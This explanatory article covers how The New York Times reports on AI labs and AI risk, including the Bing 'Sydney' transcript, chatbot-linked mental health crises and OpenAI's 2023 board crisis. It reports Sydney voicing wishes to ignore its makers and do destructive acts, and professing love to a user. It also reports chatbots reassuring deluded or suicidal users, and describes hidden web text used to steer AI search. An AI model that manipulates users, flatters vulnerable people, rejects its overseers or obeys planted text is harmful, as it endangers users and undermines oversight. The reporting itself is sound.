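# The New York Times and its coverage of AI labs and AI risk

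## Who covers artificial intelligence at The New York Times?

The New York Times, an American daily newspaper, has been writing about artificial intelligence for about half a century. Its reporters follow the companies that build the most advanced systems, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's ventures. Its columnists debate how those systems will affect jobs, politics and perhaps human survival. The company that owns the paper also has a stake in the subject, since it has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement since December 2023.

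A few terms recur in this coverage. A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or exceed people at almost any mental task, though definitions vary. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The rationalists are a community that formed around blogs such as LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, and much of the early concern about AI risk came from them.

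### News reports, columns, guest essays and podcasts

Newsroom rules require the reporter of a news report to attribute claims, ask the people concerned for comment and keep personal opinions out. A column gives a regular writer's own view. A guest essay is an outside writer's argument published by the Opinion department; the paper called these op-eds until 2021.

The newsroom and Opinion have separate heads, who do not always agree. In July 2026 the executive editor, Joe Kahn, said his newsroom "wouldn't have" run an article by the Opinion columnist Nicholas Kristof on a subject unrelated to AI (DeFrank, 2026, *NYT Executive Editor Joe Kahn Says He 'Wouldn't Have' Run...*). Kathleen Kingsbury, who runs Opinion, took over after James Bennet resigned over an op-ed that called for federal troops to suppress protests (Nieman Lab, 2021, *The New York Times' new opinion editor, Kathleen Kingsbury*).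 Opinion editors are therefore accountable for what outside contributors write, even though the arguments are the contributors' own.

Some columnists work for the newsroom. Kevin Roose, for years the paper's best-known voice on AI, was a technology columnist there, and the editors he thanked when he left included Pui-Wing Tam, who runs the technology desk. Like Roose, Ezra Klein gives his own views, but he writes for Opinion and answers to different bosses.

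The New York Times' podcasts mix news and opinion, and listeners have to work out for themselves which role each speaker has. On one October 2026 episode of *Hard Fork*, the paper's weekly technology show, a religion correspondent, a technology reporter and an Opinion writer discussed Anthropic's meetings with religious scholars. Two weeks earlier, the same feed carried an Opinion interview by Ezra Klein with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks predictions of imminent doom are overblown.

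### Thirty years of articles

The best measurement of how the Times wrote about AI before the chatbots comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast at Stanford and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. They collected the more than 3 million articles the Times published between January 1986 and May 2016 and extracted just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism on five-point scales. They also marked which hopes and fears from a list appeared in it.

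The share of New York Times articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, when the field entered one of its "winters" of disappointment and lost funding, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds became more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fear of job losses also rose sharply, while complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then faded.

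The figures on specific fears are less reliable than those on the amount of coverage. Workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. For hopes and fears, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if even one of three workers had applied it. When they tested that rule on concerns about military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but lost 41% of the true cases. They chose the looser rule because they had little data. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, in fewer than three of every hundred paragraphs. A tripling from so small a base is a real but noisy signal. Fast and Horvitz also found the same upward trend when they trained a classifier on the Times paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, so the rise is less likely to be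 a quirk of one newspaper.

They could not say what caused the jump in 2009, but they pointed to the revival of neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and to a front-page Times story. The story covered a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where computer scientists discussed whether research might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, one of the two people measuring the coverage, had convened the meeting and so had helped bring about some of that coverage.

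### The writers

John Markoff, who covered computing for the Times from 1988 until he retired at the end of 2016, wrote that front-page story. He wrote about AI mostly as science and engineering. He reported on Google's self-driving cars in 2010 and, in 2012, on a Google network of 16,000 processors that had learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos. Fast and Horvitz quote his 2014 report on a century-long Stanford study of AI's effects as their example of pessimism.

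Cade Metz joined The New York Times in 2017. He was previously a senior staff writer at WIRED and US editor of The Register, a British technology site, according to The Org's *Cade Metz*. His book *Genius Makers* (2021) is a history of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It follows the researchers who persisted with the approach and the companies that then bid for them. Some rationalist readers fault the book for missing the largest development of its time, the discovery that language models improve steadily as they grow. The book came out months after OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that convinced many people of this.

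Geoffrey Hinton, the central figure of the book, gave Metz his most widely read story. In May 2023 Hinton told him that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that a part of him now regretted his life's work. The news report had force because few people had done more than Hinton to make the technology work. Hinton raised one objection afterwards, writing on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google and that he thought the company had acted responsibly.

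In December 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Metz and three colleagues published "Ego, Fear and Money", an account of how the race to build AI began. It opens at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, where Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page argued over whether AI would endanger humanity. Its thesis is that the people who most feared the technology founded companies to build it, partly because they didn't trust anyone else to do so.

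Roose came to AI less directly. He started out covering Wall Street for The Times, left for New York magazine and returned as a technology columnist. In his farewell letter, *Leaving The Times*, Roose recalls pitching a talk show about cryptocurrency and other fads of 2021 with his friend Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer. The Times turned it down. Then the technology journalist Kara Swisher gave up her Times podcast, opening a slot for *Hard Fork*, which launched in October 2022. ChatGPT came out some weeks later. In February 2023, Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and it made him famous well outside the technology world. "The more we talked about AI, the more people listened," Newton (2026) writes in *What was Hard Fork?*. Over nearly 200 episodes, the two hosts had unusual access, interviewing Altman twice,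 Anthropic's Dario Amodei twice and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis three times. Newton disclosed in the same column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Kashmir Hill, a reporter, became known at the paper in 2020 for her investigation of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. She has since reported on people whose conversations with chatbots led to delusion and crisis. Ezra Klein, a founder of the news site Vox, has repeatedly asked in his Opinion column and podcast since 2023 what governments should do about AI.

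The beat extends far beyond these names. It includes the chips that AI runs on, the export rules that keep them from China, the use of AI in warfare and election campaigns, and the fights over regulation in Washington and Brussels. Recent *Hard Fork* show notes link to Times stories on a federal inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic and on how Meta uses data centers to reduce its taxes.

### The Slate Star Codex dispute

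Metz's article about the blog Slate Star Codex did more than any other to sour relations between the Times and the people who worry most about AI. He began work on it in 2020. The blog's author, a psychiatrist, wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. The article looked likely to be friendly, since it was supposed to be about how early Alexander had seen the threat of COVID-19. But Metz told him that Times policy required real names, and Alexander responded that June by deleting the whole blog.

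Alexander wanted his name left out because he worried about his own safety and about what would happen to his patients if his clinic dismissed him, according to Lewis-Kraus (2020), who covered the affair for The New Yorker. One of his commenters had recently described a swatting, a hoax call that sends armed police to a victim's home, and Alexander lived with ten housemates, including a three-year-old and an infant. Thousands of people signed a petition asking the paper not to print the name, and the psychologist Steven Pinker was an early signatory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took Alexander's side in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* on the day the news broke.

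How much privacy was left to protect is debatable. *Go read this slate star codex silicon valley nytimes blog*, a copy of a post from the technology site The Verge, reports Metz saying that he had easily found the surname online and that angry fans harassed him and his editor after the blog's farewell post. Even Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, which is hostile to the paper, concedes that a Google search would turn up the name. Reason objects that the Times was inconsistent, since it had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar cases. A name that a determined reader can find is also less exposed than one that any patient sees at the top of a search, in the country's most prominent newspaper.

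By the time the article ran, in February 2021, Alexander had moved to the newsletter platform Substack and published his surname, Siskind, himself. Metz's piece, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", presented the blog as the centre of the rationalist community and as a way to understand the thinking of the people who run the technology industry, including some at the leading AI labs. Metz also dwelt on the blog's tolerance for far-right commenters and for discussion of race and intelligence. He wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with" Charles Murray in one post, whom he identified as the author who had proposed a link between race and I.Q.

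That sentence became the main point of dispute. The post was about poverty, and in it Alexander agreed with Murray on whether poor people can be retrained and on a guaranteed basic income. In his reply, *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander called the piece negative and accused the paper of implying that he shared Murray's views on race. Metz's wording was literally accurate, but a reader who did not look up the post would almost certainly have misunderstood what it said.

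Metz has defended his Slate Star Codex story on the record. In March 2024, the rationalist blogger ZMD put the charge of guilt by association to him and published the exchange as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz replied that what he had written was true, that readers could interpret it in different ways, and that he had far more reporting behind the story than appeared in it. He said that the community and Alexander did often circle around those subjects. He also found it ironic that people who believe in exploring every idea objected when a reporter explored theirs. His reply fairly answers the claim that the subject was off limits, but it does not really address the narrower complaint about one post and what it contained.

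Part of the trouble was that people were arguing about several things at once. *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, lists half a dozen questions in the controversy, including whether the Times should have used Alexander's name and whether the article was fair. A reader could think the Times was entitled to print the name but that the article was unfair, or the reverse. A few people close to the community found little to object to in the article.

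The distrust lasted and had practical effects. In Aaronson (2021), *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson read the article as an argument that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs, but said he would keep talking to journalists, including Metz. He changed his mind within days, as he explained in another post in his *Archive for February, 2021*. He later spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, which made him the sort of source a reporter on this beat needs. In 2024, ZMD's friends told him that it was fine to talk to journalists, but not to Metz. The argument resumed in August 2025, when Metz wrote about Lighthaven, a rationalist meeting place in Berkeley, under the headline "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". Metz again agreed to be interviewed, and in ZMD, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, the blogger told him that the religious angle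 was editorializing and did not belong in a news article.

### The changes of 2026

Most of the people readers associated with AI at the Times have left or are leaving. Roose announced in June 2026 that he was leaving to start a company with Newton. He expected their last episode of *Hard Fork* together to come out in August, but it appeared on 18 September. Their new show, *Machine Gods*, is a partnership with NPR, the public radio network. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*, quote Roose as promising "AI realism" rather than utopia or catastrophe. He has also become a contributing writer at The Atlantic (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic*). Mike Isaac, one of the four reporters on "Ego, Fear and Money", is leaving too, according to Roush (2026), *NY Times tech reporter Isaac is departing*. Korach (2026), in *The Times' Talent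 Trap*, counts the Opinion columnist Ross Douthat among a string of departures that have irritated the paper's leadership.

The Times has been hiring to fill the gaps. In October the technology desk hired two reporters from The Information, a business news site, and gave each a single subject. Cory Weinberg covers Anthropic, and Grace Kay covers Musk's AI efforts. Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team* reproduces the staff memo announcing the hires. Max Read, who writes a newsletter on technology and the internet and has criticized the Times's AI coverage, became guest host of *Hard Fork* at the start of October for "the next few months", according to the show's notes.

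Opinion is also expanding. At the end of June it advertised for an editor to lead its work on AI, at $160,000 to $180,000 a year. The duties listed in the advertisement, The New York Times' *Editor at Large, Opinion, A.I.*, include managing a group of columnists and recruiting guest essayists with specialist knowledge. In early November Lauren Kelley took over guest essays on AI, health, science and climate, according to a memo by Rose (2026), in *The New York Times announces updates on Opinion's guest essay team*. On 17 November Kingsbury (2026), in *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion*, named Jasmine Sun as a writer who would produce a weekly AI newsletter, contribute to the paper's editorials on technology and appear occasionally on a relaunched *Hard Fork*. Sun had been a product manager at Substack and had helped research and edit Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*.

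Sun faced a complaint about money in her first days in the role. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed it on 29 November in *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助* (2026). Its source was ZeroHedge, a US financial blog with a reputation for conspiracy theories, so the details call for some caution. Earlier in the year, Sun had received $50,000 as a reporter in residence at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that owned Anthropic shares. On 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price for its stock market debut, the Times published her essay on what the company's employees believe, without mentioning the payment. Omidyar Network's stake was worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The organisation replied that its resident reporters have full editorial independence, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the essay. The complaint also covered a grant from the Tarbell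 Center for AI Journalism, whose largest backers include the charity of an early Anthropic investor. That part is weaker, because Tarbell's director said the grant had paid for a different article, on data centers, which disclosed it. The complaint about the residency is harder to dismiss, because a one-line disclosure under the essay would have let readers judge for themselves.

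## What did the "Sydney" conversation show, and has the Times exaggerated what AI can do?

On the night of Valentine's Day 2023, Kevin Roose tested the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI, and Microsoft had opened it to journalists and other testers a week earlier. Roose told Thompson (2023) on a podcast that he had seen screenshots of people pushing it to its limits and wanted to try the same. The conversation lasted about two hours. The Times published his column on 16 February with the full transcript of about 10,000 words, and put the story on its front page. Publishing the transcript was a good decision because it lets readers see both Roose's prompts and the chatbot's replies.

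### The transcript

Bing began formally, describing itself as the chat mode of a search engine. Roose asked how it felt about its rules and what new ability it would like. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, a close reading of the transcript, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) of the University of Bergen write that after four such questions the replies became emotional, repetitive and almost childlike, and included a wish to see the northern lights.

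Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of the "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked Bing about its own. Bing replied that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, to ignore the Bing team, and to "destroy whatever I want". *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) reported that Bing also listed destructive acts such a self might commit, including hacking websites and deleting data, and then accused Roose of manipulating it. Roose told Thompson that the fantasies also included stealing nuclear secrets and releasing a deadly virus.

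Roose also asked Bing who had trained it. Bing named Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names of textbook examples, and invented surnames when he asked for them. When he doubted the names were real, Bing replied that its trainers were hiding their identities from it. Roose suggested they were probably afraid it would become too powerful and betray them, and Bing agreed. It asked whether he trusted and liked it. He typed that he did, and it replied that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

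Roose then resisted, writing that he was happily married, but Bing insisted that he wasn't. He asked about films and programming languages, and the declarations of love continued. Finally he asked for help buying a rake and got sensible shopping advice. Roine and colleagues treat the rake request as the point where the declarations stopped, but they soon resumed. NPR's account, carried in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), quotes a later message, "I just want to love you".

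### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft blamed long conversations and the user's tone. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, it wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which one it was answering. The model also tended to mirror the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend", though Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting and most people would never see it. In Mollman (2023), Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, similarly said of Roose's chat that the further a user teases the model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

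On Friday 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. It argued that most people find what they need within five turns, according to Tom's Guide's *Bing with ChatGPT is getting limited to just 5 questions per session*. Testers complained, and Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* records that the company raised the limits to 6 and 60 within days. Roose recalled an initial cap of 11 replies, which neither Microsoft post mentions. Microsoft later raised the session limit to 30 turns. The chatbot also became far more likely to refuse to discuss itself.

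### Role-play or a faulty product?

There is a serious case, based on how language models work, that Roose largely got what he asked for. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. The company opens each conversation with hidden text describing a helpful assistant, and the model plays that part by predicting what is likely to come next. But every new message adds to the text, so a user can draw the model into a different part, "deliberately or unwittingly". Fiction is full of rejected lovers and of machines that turn on their makers, so when a conversation begins like one of those stories, the model is likely to continue it. On this view, there was no true Sydney behind Bing for Roose to discover.

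Roose introduced much of the conversation's material, including the shadow self and the frightened engineers. But he did not ask for a declaration of love, and he spent the last third of the conversation trying to steer away from the subject.

Other testers got strange results with much less effort. One person who only wanted to know where *Avatar 2* was showing ended up arguing with Bing about what year it was, and Bing demanded an apology. Bing also called Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press ugly and compared him to Hitler. The person asking about *Avatar 2* wasn't coaxing the chatbot into role-play, so leading questions can't be the whole explanation.

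Microsoft plainly did not intend Sydney's behaviour, but it had some warning. Roose found its staff "clearly surprised", and Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected hours-long personal conversations. He also called the bad cases a handful among a million tester previews. But Fortune (2023) found that Sydney had rattled users months earlier. A complaint about its rude and grandiose replies had been on Microsoft's support forum since November 2022. Microsoft could have tested a two-hour conversation itself before opening Sydney to the public. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release such a product.

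Shanahan and colleagues recognise that the role-play account does not make the episode harmless. They write that once a system can send emails or influence the person reading, the difference between playing a dangerous agent and being one starts to look "a little moot".

Researchers have since measured the effect that Microsoft described. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They found that the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant, which gave the researchers a scale on which to place any reply. They then had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end of the scale when the subject was coding or writing, and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations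 and in philosophical ones about AI. Practical requests kept the models near the assistant end, and they moved furthest from it when the user pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what their experience was like, or disclosed distress.

Most of Roose's questions belong to the first group, and his question about the rake belongs to the second. Lu and colleagues also found that a reply's position depended mostly on the latest message, which fits Bing's sudden return to shopping advice but fits its later relapse less well. Their models were small, recent and open, while Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, so the match is only suggestive. Still, it supports both readings of the transcript. Roose's questions were of the kind that cause drift, and drift can happen without trickery because training, in their words, "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant role.

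*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes research that found significant drift in an older open model within eight rounds of talking to itself. Newer models can drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, even though coding was one of the safe subjects in the shorter conversations. A single reminder of the intended role largely restored the usual tone. An important limitation is that the models were continuing transcripts produced by other systems, and they might drift less in their own sessions.

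### What other chatbots wrote about Roose

In August 2024 Roose reported that chatbots from several companies were describing him with suspicion or hostility. A user had shown that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 would produce a rant about him in Sydney's voice. That version was a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant, so the rant was closer to pastiche than to an opinion. Roose attributed the hostility to later models being trained on his column and the many articles about it, which led them to associate his name with the end of Sydney.

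Roose tried to repair his reputation. On the advice of specialists, he added flattering text to his website in white letters that machines could read but human visitors couldn't see. As a test, he included a claim that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. The chatbots' answers became friendlier, though ChatGPT treated the prize as a joke. Roose now says of the experiment, "It worked, sort of."

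The experiment shows less about training than it seems to. Training a new model takes months, so answers that improve within days must come from chatbots searching the web and reading his site. It usefully shows how easily someone can steer AI search, but not whether the original hostility came from training. His evidence that it did was a collection of individual replies.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether writing about AI affects how models trained on it behave. They trained several models from scratch on data that differed only in the amount and kind of writing about AI, then asked each to choose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose badly 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the figure to 31%, and adding stories about well-behaved AI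 lowered it to 9%. Adding stories about badly behaved AI raised it only to 51%, with no increase on questions the stories did not cover. After the usual assistant training, the model trained on those stories about bad behavior did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. So what people write about AI does influence how models behave, but a few notorious articles are unlikely to do lasting damage. The study did not examine models' attitudes to individual people.

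### The fear of influence, and the deaths

Roose wrote in his original column that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these systems. He worried instead that they would learn to influence people and sometimes persuade them to do harm (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes*, 2023). The Times's later reporting provides a partial check on that prediction.

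Roose reported one of the first widely known cases in October 2024. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had become deeply attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for role-playing with chatbots, before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued Character.AI and Google. Character.AI expressed condolences and added safety features. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused his death.

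Kashmir Hill's reporting in 2025 showed that the problem went beyond one app and beyond teenagers. People had been writing to Times journalists to say that ChatGPT had revealed hidden truths to them. In June Hill published an account of several such users, based on interviews and their chat logs. In August she and Dylan Freedman examined in detail the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT had convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Brooks gave the reporters his complete chat history, which they asked experts to review. When they had chatbots from Anthropic and Google pick up the conversation partway through, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

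That month Hill also wrote about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide in April after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. The company told the Times that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Microsoft had written something similar about Bing two and a half years earlier. In court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

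By November, Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries had identified nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI had told Hill earlier in the year that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour. The two reporters also interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that the company had released an update in April 2025 partly because users who tried it came back more often, even though some staff found it too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

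These stories are strong evidence of what chatbots wrote to people in trouble, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots caused the trouble. The Times learned of the cases from people who contacted reporters, from families and from lawsuits, and some of the people involved might have had a crisis without ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users, more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both are common enough that a product with 800 million users would have many users with these conditions even if it did no harm. Measuring the harm would require comparing chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, which a newspaper can't easily do.

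The conversations themselves are the best evidence that the chatbots contributed. Brooks repeatedly asked whether he was deluding himself, and ChatGPT reassured him. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, a model talking to a simulated user in distress drifted out of its assistant role and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Roine and colleagues compare the pattern to improvised theatre, in which actors accept whatever a partner offers and build on it, except that a chatbot seldom pushes back. They attribute this to training that aims to maximise engagement, but a close reading of transcripts can't establish that. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account of the April update supports the explanation better.

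Roose was right to expect that chatbots would influence people, and said so when most coverage was about factual mistakes. But Sydney argued with him and tried to talk him out of his marriage, whereas most of the people in Hill's stories came to harm with a chatbot that agreed with them.

### The AGI columns

In March 2025, Roose and Ezra Klein published similar warnings within two weeks of each other. Klein's warning introduced an interview with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser. Klein wrote that person after person from the labs and government had told him they expected AGI within two or three years. He acknowledged that nobody knew how it would affect jobs or war. Roose predicted that one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly sooner. He argued that the people closest to the technology were worried, that the models kept improving,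 and that preparing too much was a smaller mistake than preparing too little. Weeks later he wrote about *AI 2027*, a scenario with a similarly short timeline.

Roose's forecast is about what companies will claim by the end of 2027. It is a poor test of the technology, because a company can make such a claim whenever it suits. His underlying judgement, that most people were underestimating the pace of progress, has held up well. AI systems have since solved some famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They still fail at plenty of paid work that a competent professional would finish, so they are some way from the AGI that Klein's sources predicted, as the term is usually defined.

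### The charge of hype

Critics of these columns object to their predictions and to the columnists' methods, and their objections to the predictions have held up worst. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent sceptic of language models, criticised an early 2025 essay by Roose about using AI to build small apps without knowing how to program. One of the apps suggested lunches from a photo of the fridge. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*, Marcus pointed out that code for almost exactly this was already online, so the AI might have reproduced it. He argued that the last 20% of such a project is far harder than the first 80%, and that someone who can't program can't debug either. He doubted that non-programmers would get such tools working well enough for serious use, except in very narrow cases.

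Much of this criticism of the essay was fair. A recipe app is an easy test, and Roose could have asked an engineer to set a harder one. But the criticism has proved a poor guide to AI's progress. AI agents now regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and the leading labs get most of their code from AI. Copying also can't explain how AI solved a mathematical problem that no one had solved before. Marcus also predicted that errors in AI-written code would persist for decades and that big projects would need human architects for another decade or two. Errors do persist, and it's too early to judge the rest. He feared that enthusiastic columns would discourage American children from learning to code, but what they should learn now seems an open question.

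Defector, a site owned by its writers, made a complaint that has held up better. In May 2024 Roose reviewed OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT with a lifelike voice. He found it telling that the company's own employees treated it like a person, and he credited the new generation of chatbots with "playful intelligence" and "basic emotional intuition". Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?* replied, with a great deal of abuse, that people paid to promote a product had promoted it, and that Roose had taken his definition of intelligence from the company selling it. A staged demonstration is poor evidence for either quality. But the article is unfair about Sydney, since Roose never believed that Bing loved him, and Sydney really was Microsoft's internal name. Roose's main conclusion in the review, that ordinary users would also treat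 ChatGPT like a person, proved correct, with terrible results in the cases of Brooks and Raine, who were using GPT-4o.

Max Read, now the guest host of *Hard Fork*, made the broadest charge in CJR's *Q&A* (2025), calling the Times "a huge driver" of the latest wave of AI hype. He mainly objected to the term AGI. Read wrote in his newsletter that it has no agreed test and that people use it for anything from a machine apocalypse to software that answers office email. One of the few checkable definitions was in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. The contract let OpenAI loosen its ties to Microsoft once OpenAI's board declared AGI, so a newspaper that treated AGI as real and imminent was helping Sam Altman. Read also distrusted the sources, because insiders had been whispering about imminent breakthroughs for years.

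Read granted that AI had become more reliable and found it useful himself. But he wrote that evidence of a slowdown was growing, and progress sped up over the next 18 months. The insiders he advised readers to discount were closer to the truth. He has the stronger argument about the word itself. Neither Klein nor Roose could say what observation would prove them wrong, and both could have made their case by naming specific tasks and dates.

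Much of the distrust stems from cryptocurrency. Defector accuses Roose of having promoted it, and Read wanted someone to explain why AI would succeed where crypto had failed. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* argues that technology reporters too readily adopt the industry's language, and reports that Casey Newton said on *Hard Fork* that he "deeply regret[ted]" trying to keep an open mind about crypto. That record was a good reason to check the two hosts' enthusiasm in 2025, but it wasn't evidence about AI itself, which more than a billion people now use.

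## What did the Times report from inside OpenAI, and how well has it held up?

Roose and Klein's AGI columns drew on what people at the labs had told them. The newsroom's reporting on OpenAI depended even more on insiders, above all in November 2023, when the company's board fired Sam Altman and would not explain why.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and had a duty to OpenAI's mission of developing AGI for everyone's benefit. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat. By late 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University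 think tank; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. In a statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. Sutskever also signed it and wrote that he regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday, Altman agreed to come back under a new board, and D'Angelo was the only outsider who kept his seat.

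### What the Times added

The paper's first long explanation, by Cade Metz on 18 November, stressed fear of the technology. It described Sutskever as increasingly worried that OpenAI's work was dangerous and that Altman was giving the danger too little attention. It also mentioned that Sutskever resented his shrinking role.

Three days later Metz, Tripp Mickle and Mike Isaac published a more specific story, based partly on a document. Toner had co-written an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her, because criticism from a director could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as ordinary scholarship. Senior figures, including Sutskever, then discussed whether she should leave the board. The reporters also found that the directors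 could not agree on who should fill several empty seats, which is why so few people could remove a chief executive.

In December the Times published a long reconstruction of the crisis. According to its unnamed sources, Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and McCauley said this was false. The New Yorker had reported about a week earlier that directors thought Altman was playing them off against one another.

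In March 2024 the Times reported that Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his management and had taken her concerns to the board, and that Sutskever had done something similar. Murati responded by telling staff that the directors had approached her and that she had given them the same feedback she had given Altman directly. She accused the old board of trying to make her a scapegoat. Sutskever's lawyer said the claim that he had approached the board was "categorically false".

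### Safety or trust?

Later evidence points to distrust of Altman as the reason the board fired him. Shear, who replaced Altman and had every reason to find out why he was fired, wrote on his first day that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT's release in advance, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The quarrel over her paper came in late October, when directors were already seriously discussing his removal. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the firing also blamed a breakdown in trust, but found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

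Sutskever's testimony is the strongest evidence, because he gave it under oath and had little to gain from it. Lawyers questioned him in October 2025 for Elon Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. The Times was therefore right about both executives, and the lawyer's denial was at best narrow, since Sutskever testified that the directors had asked him for the memo. He also admitted that he had taken Murati's word for much of it without checking with the other people involved. The board's case had the same weakness as much of the reporting about it, since it relied heavily on a few colleagues who were unhappy with Altman.

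Safety was still part of the story, because directors can't oversee it if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. The New Yorker returned to this link between honesty and safety in its April 2026 investigation of Altman, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to The Decoder's summary, a former director saw Altman as eager to please and indifferent to the consequences of deceiving people. The summary also quotes Altman as saying that his "vibes" don't fit with much traditional AI safety work.

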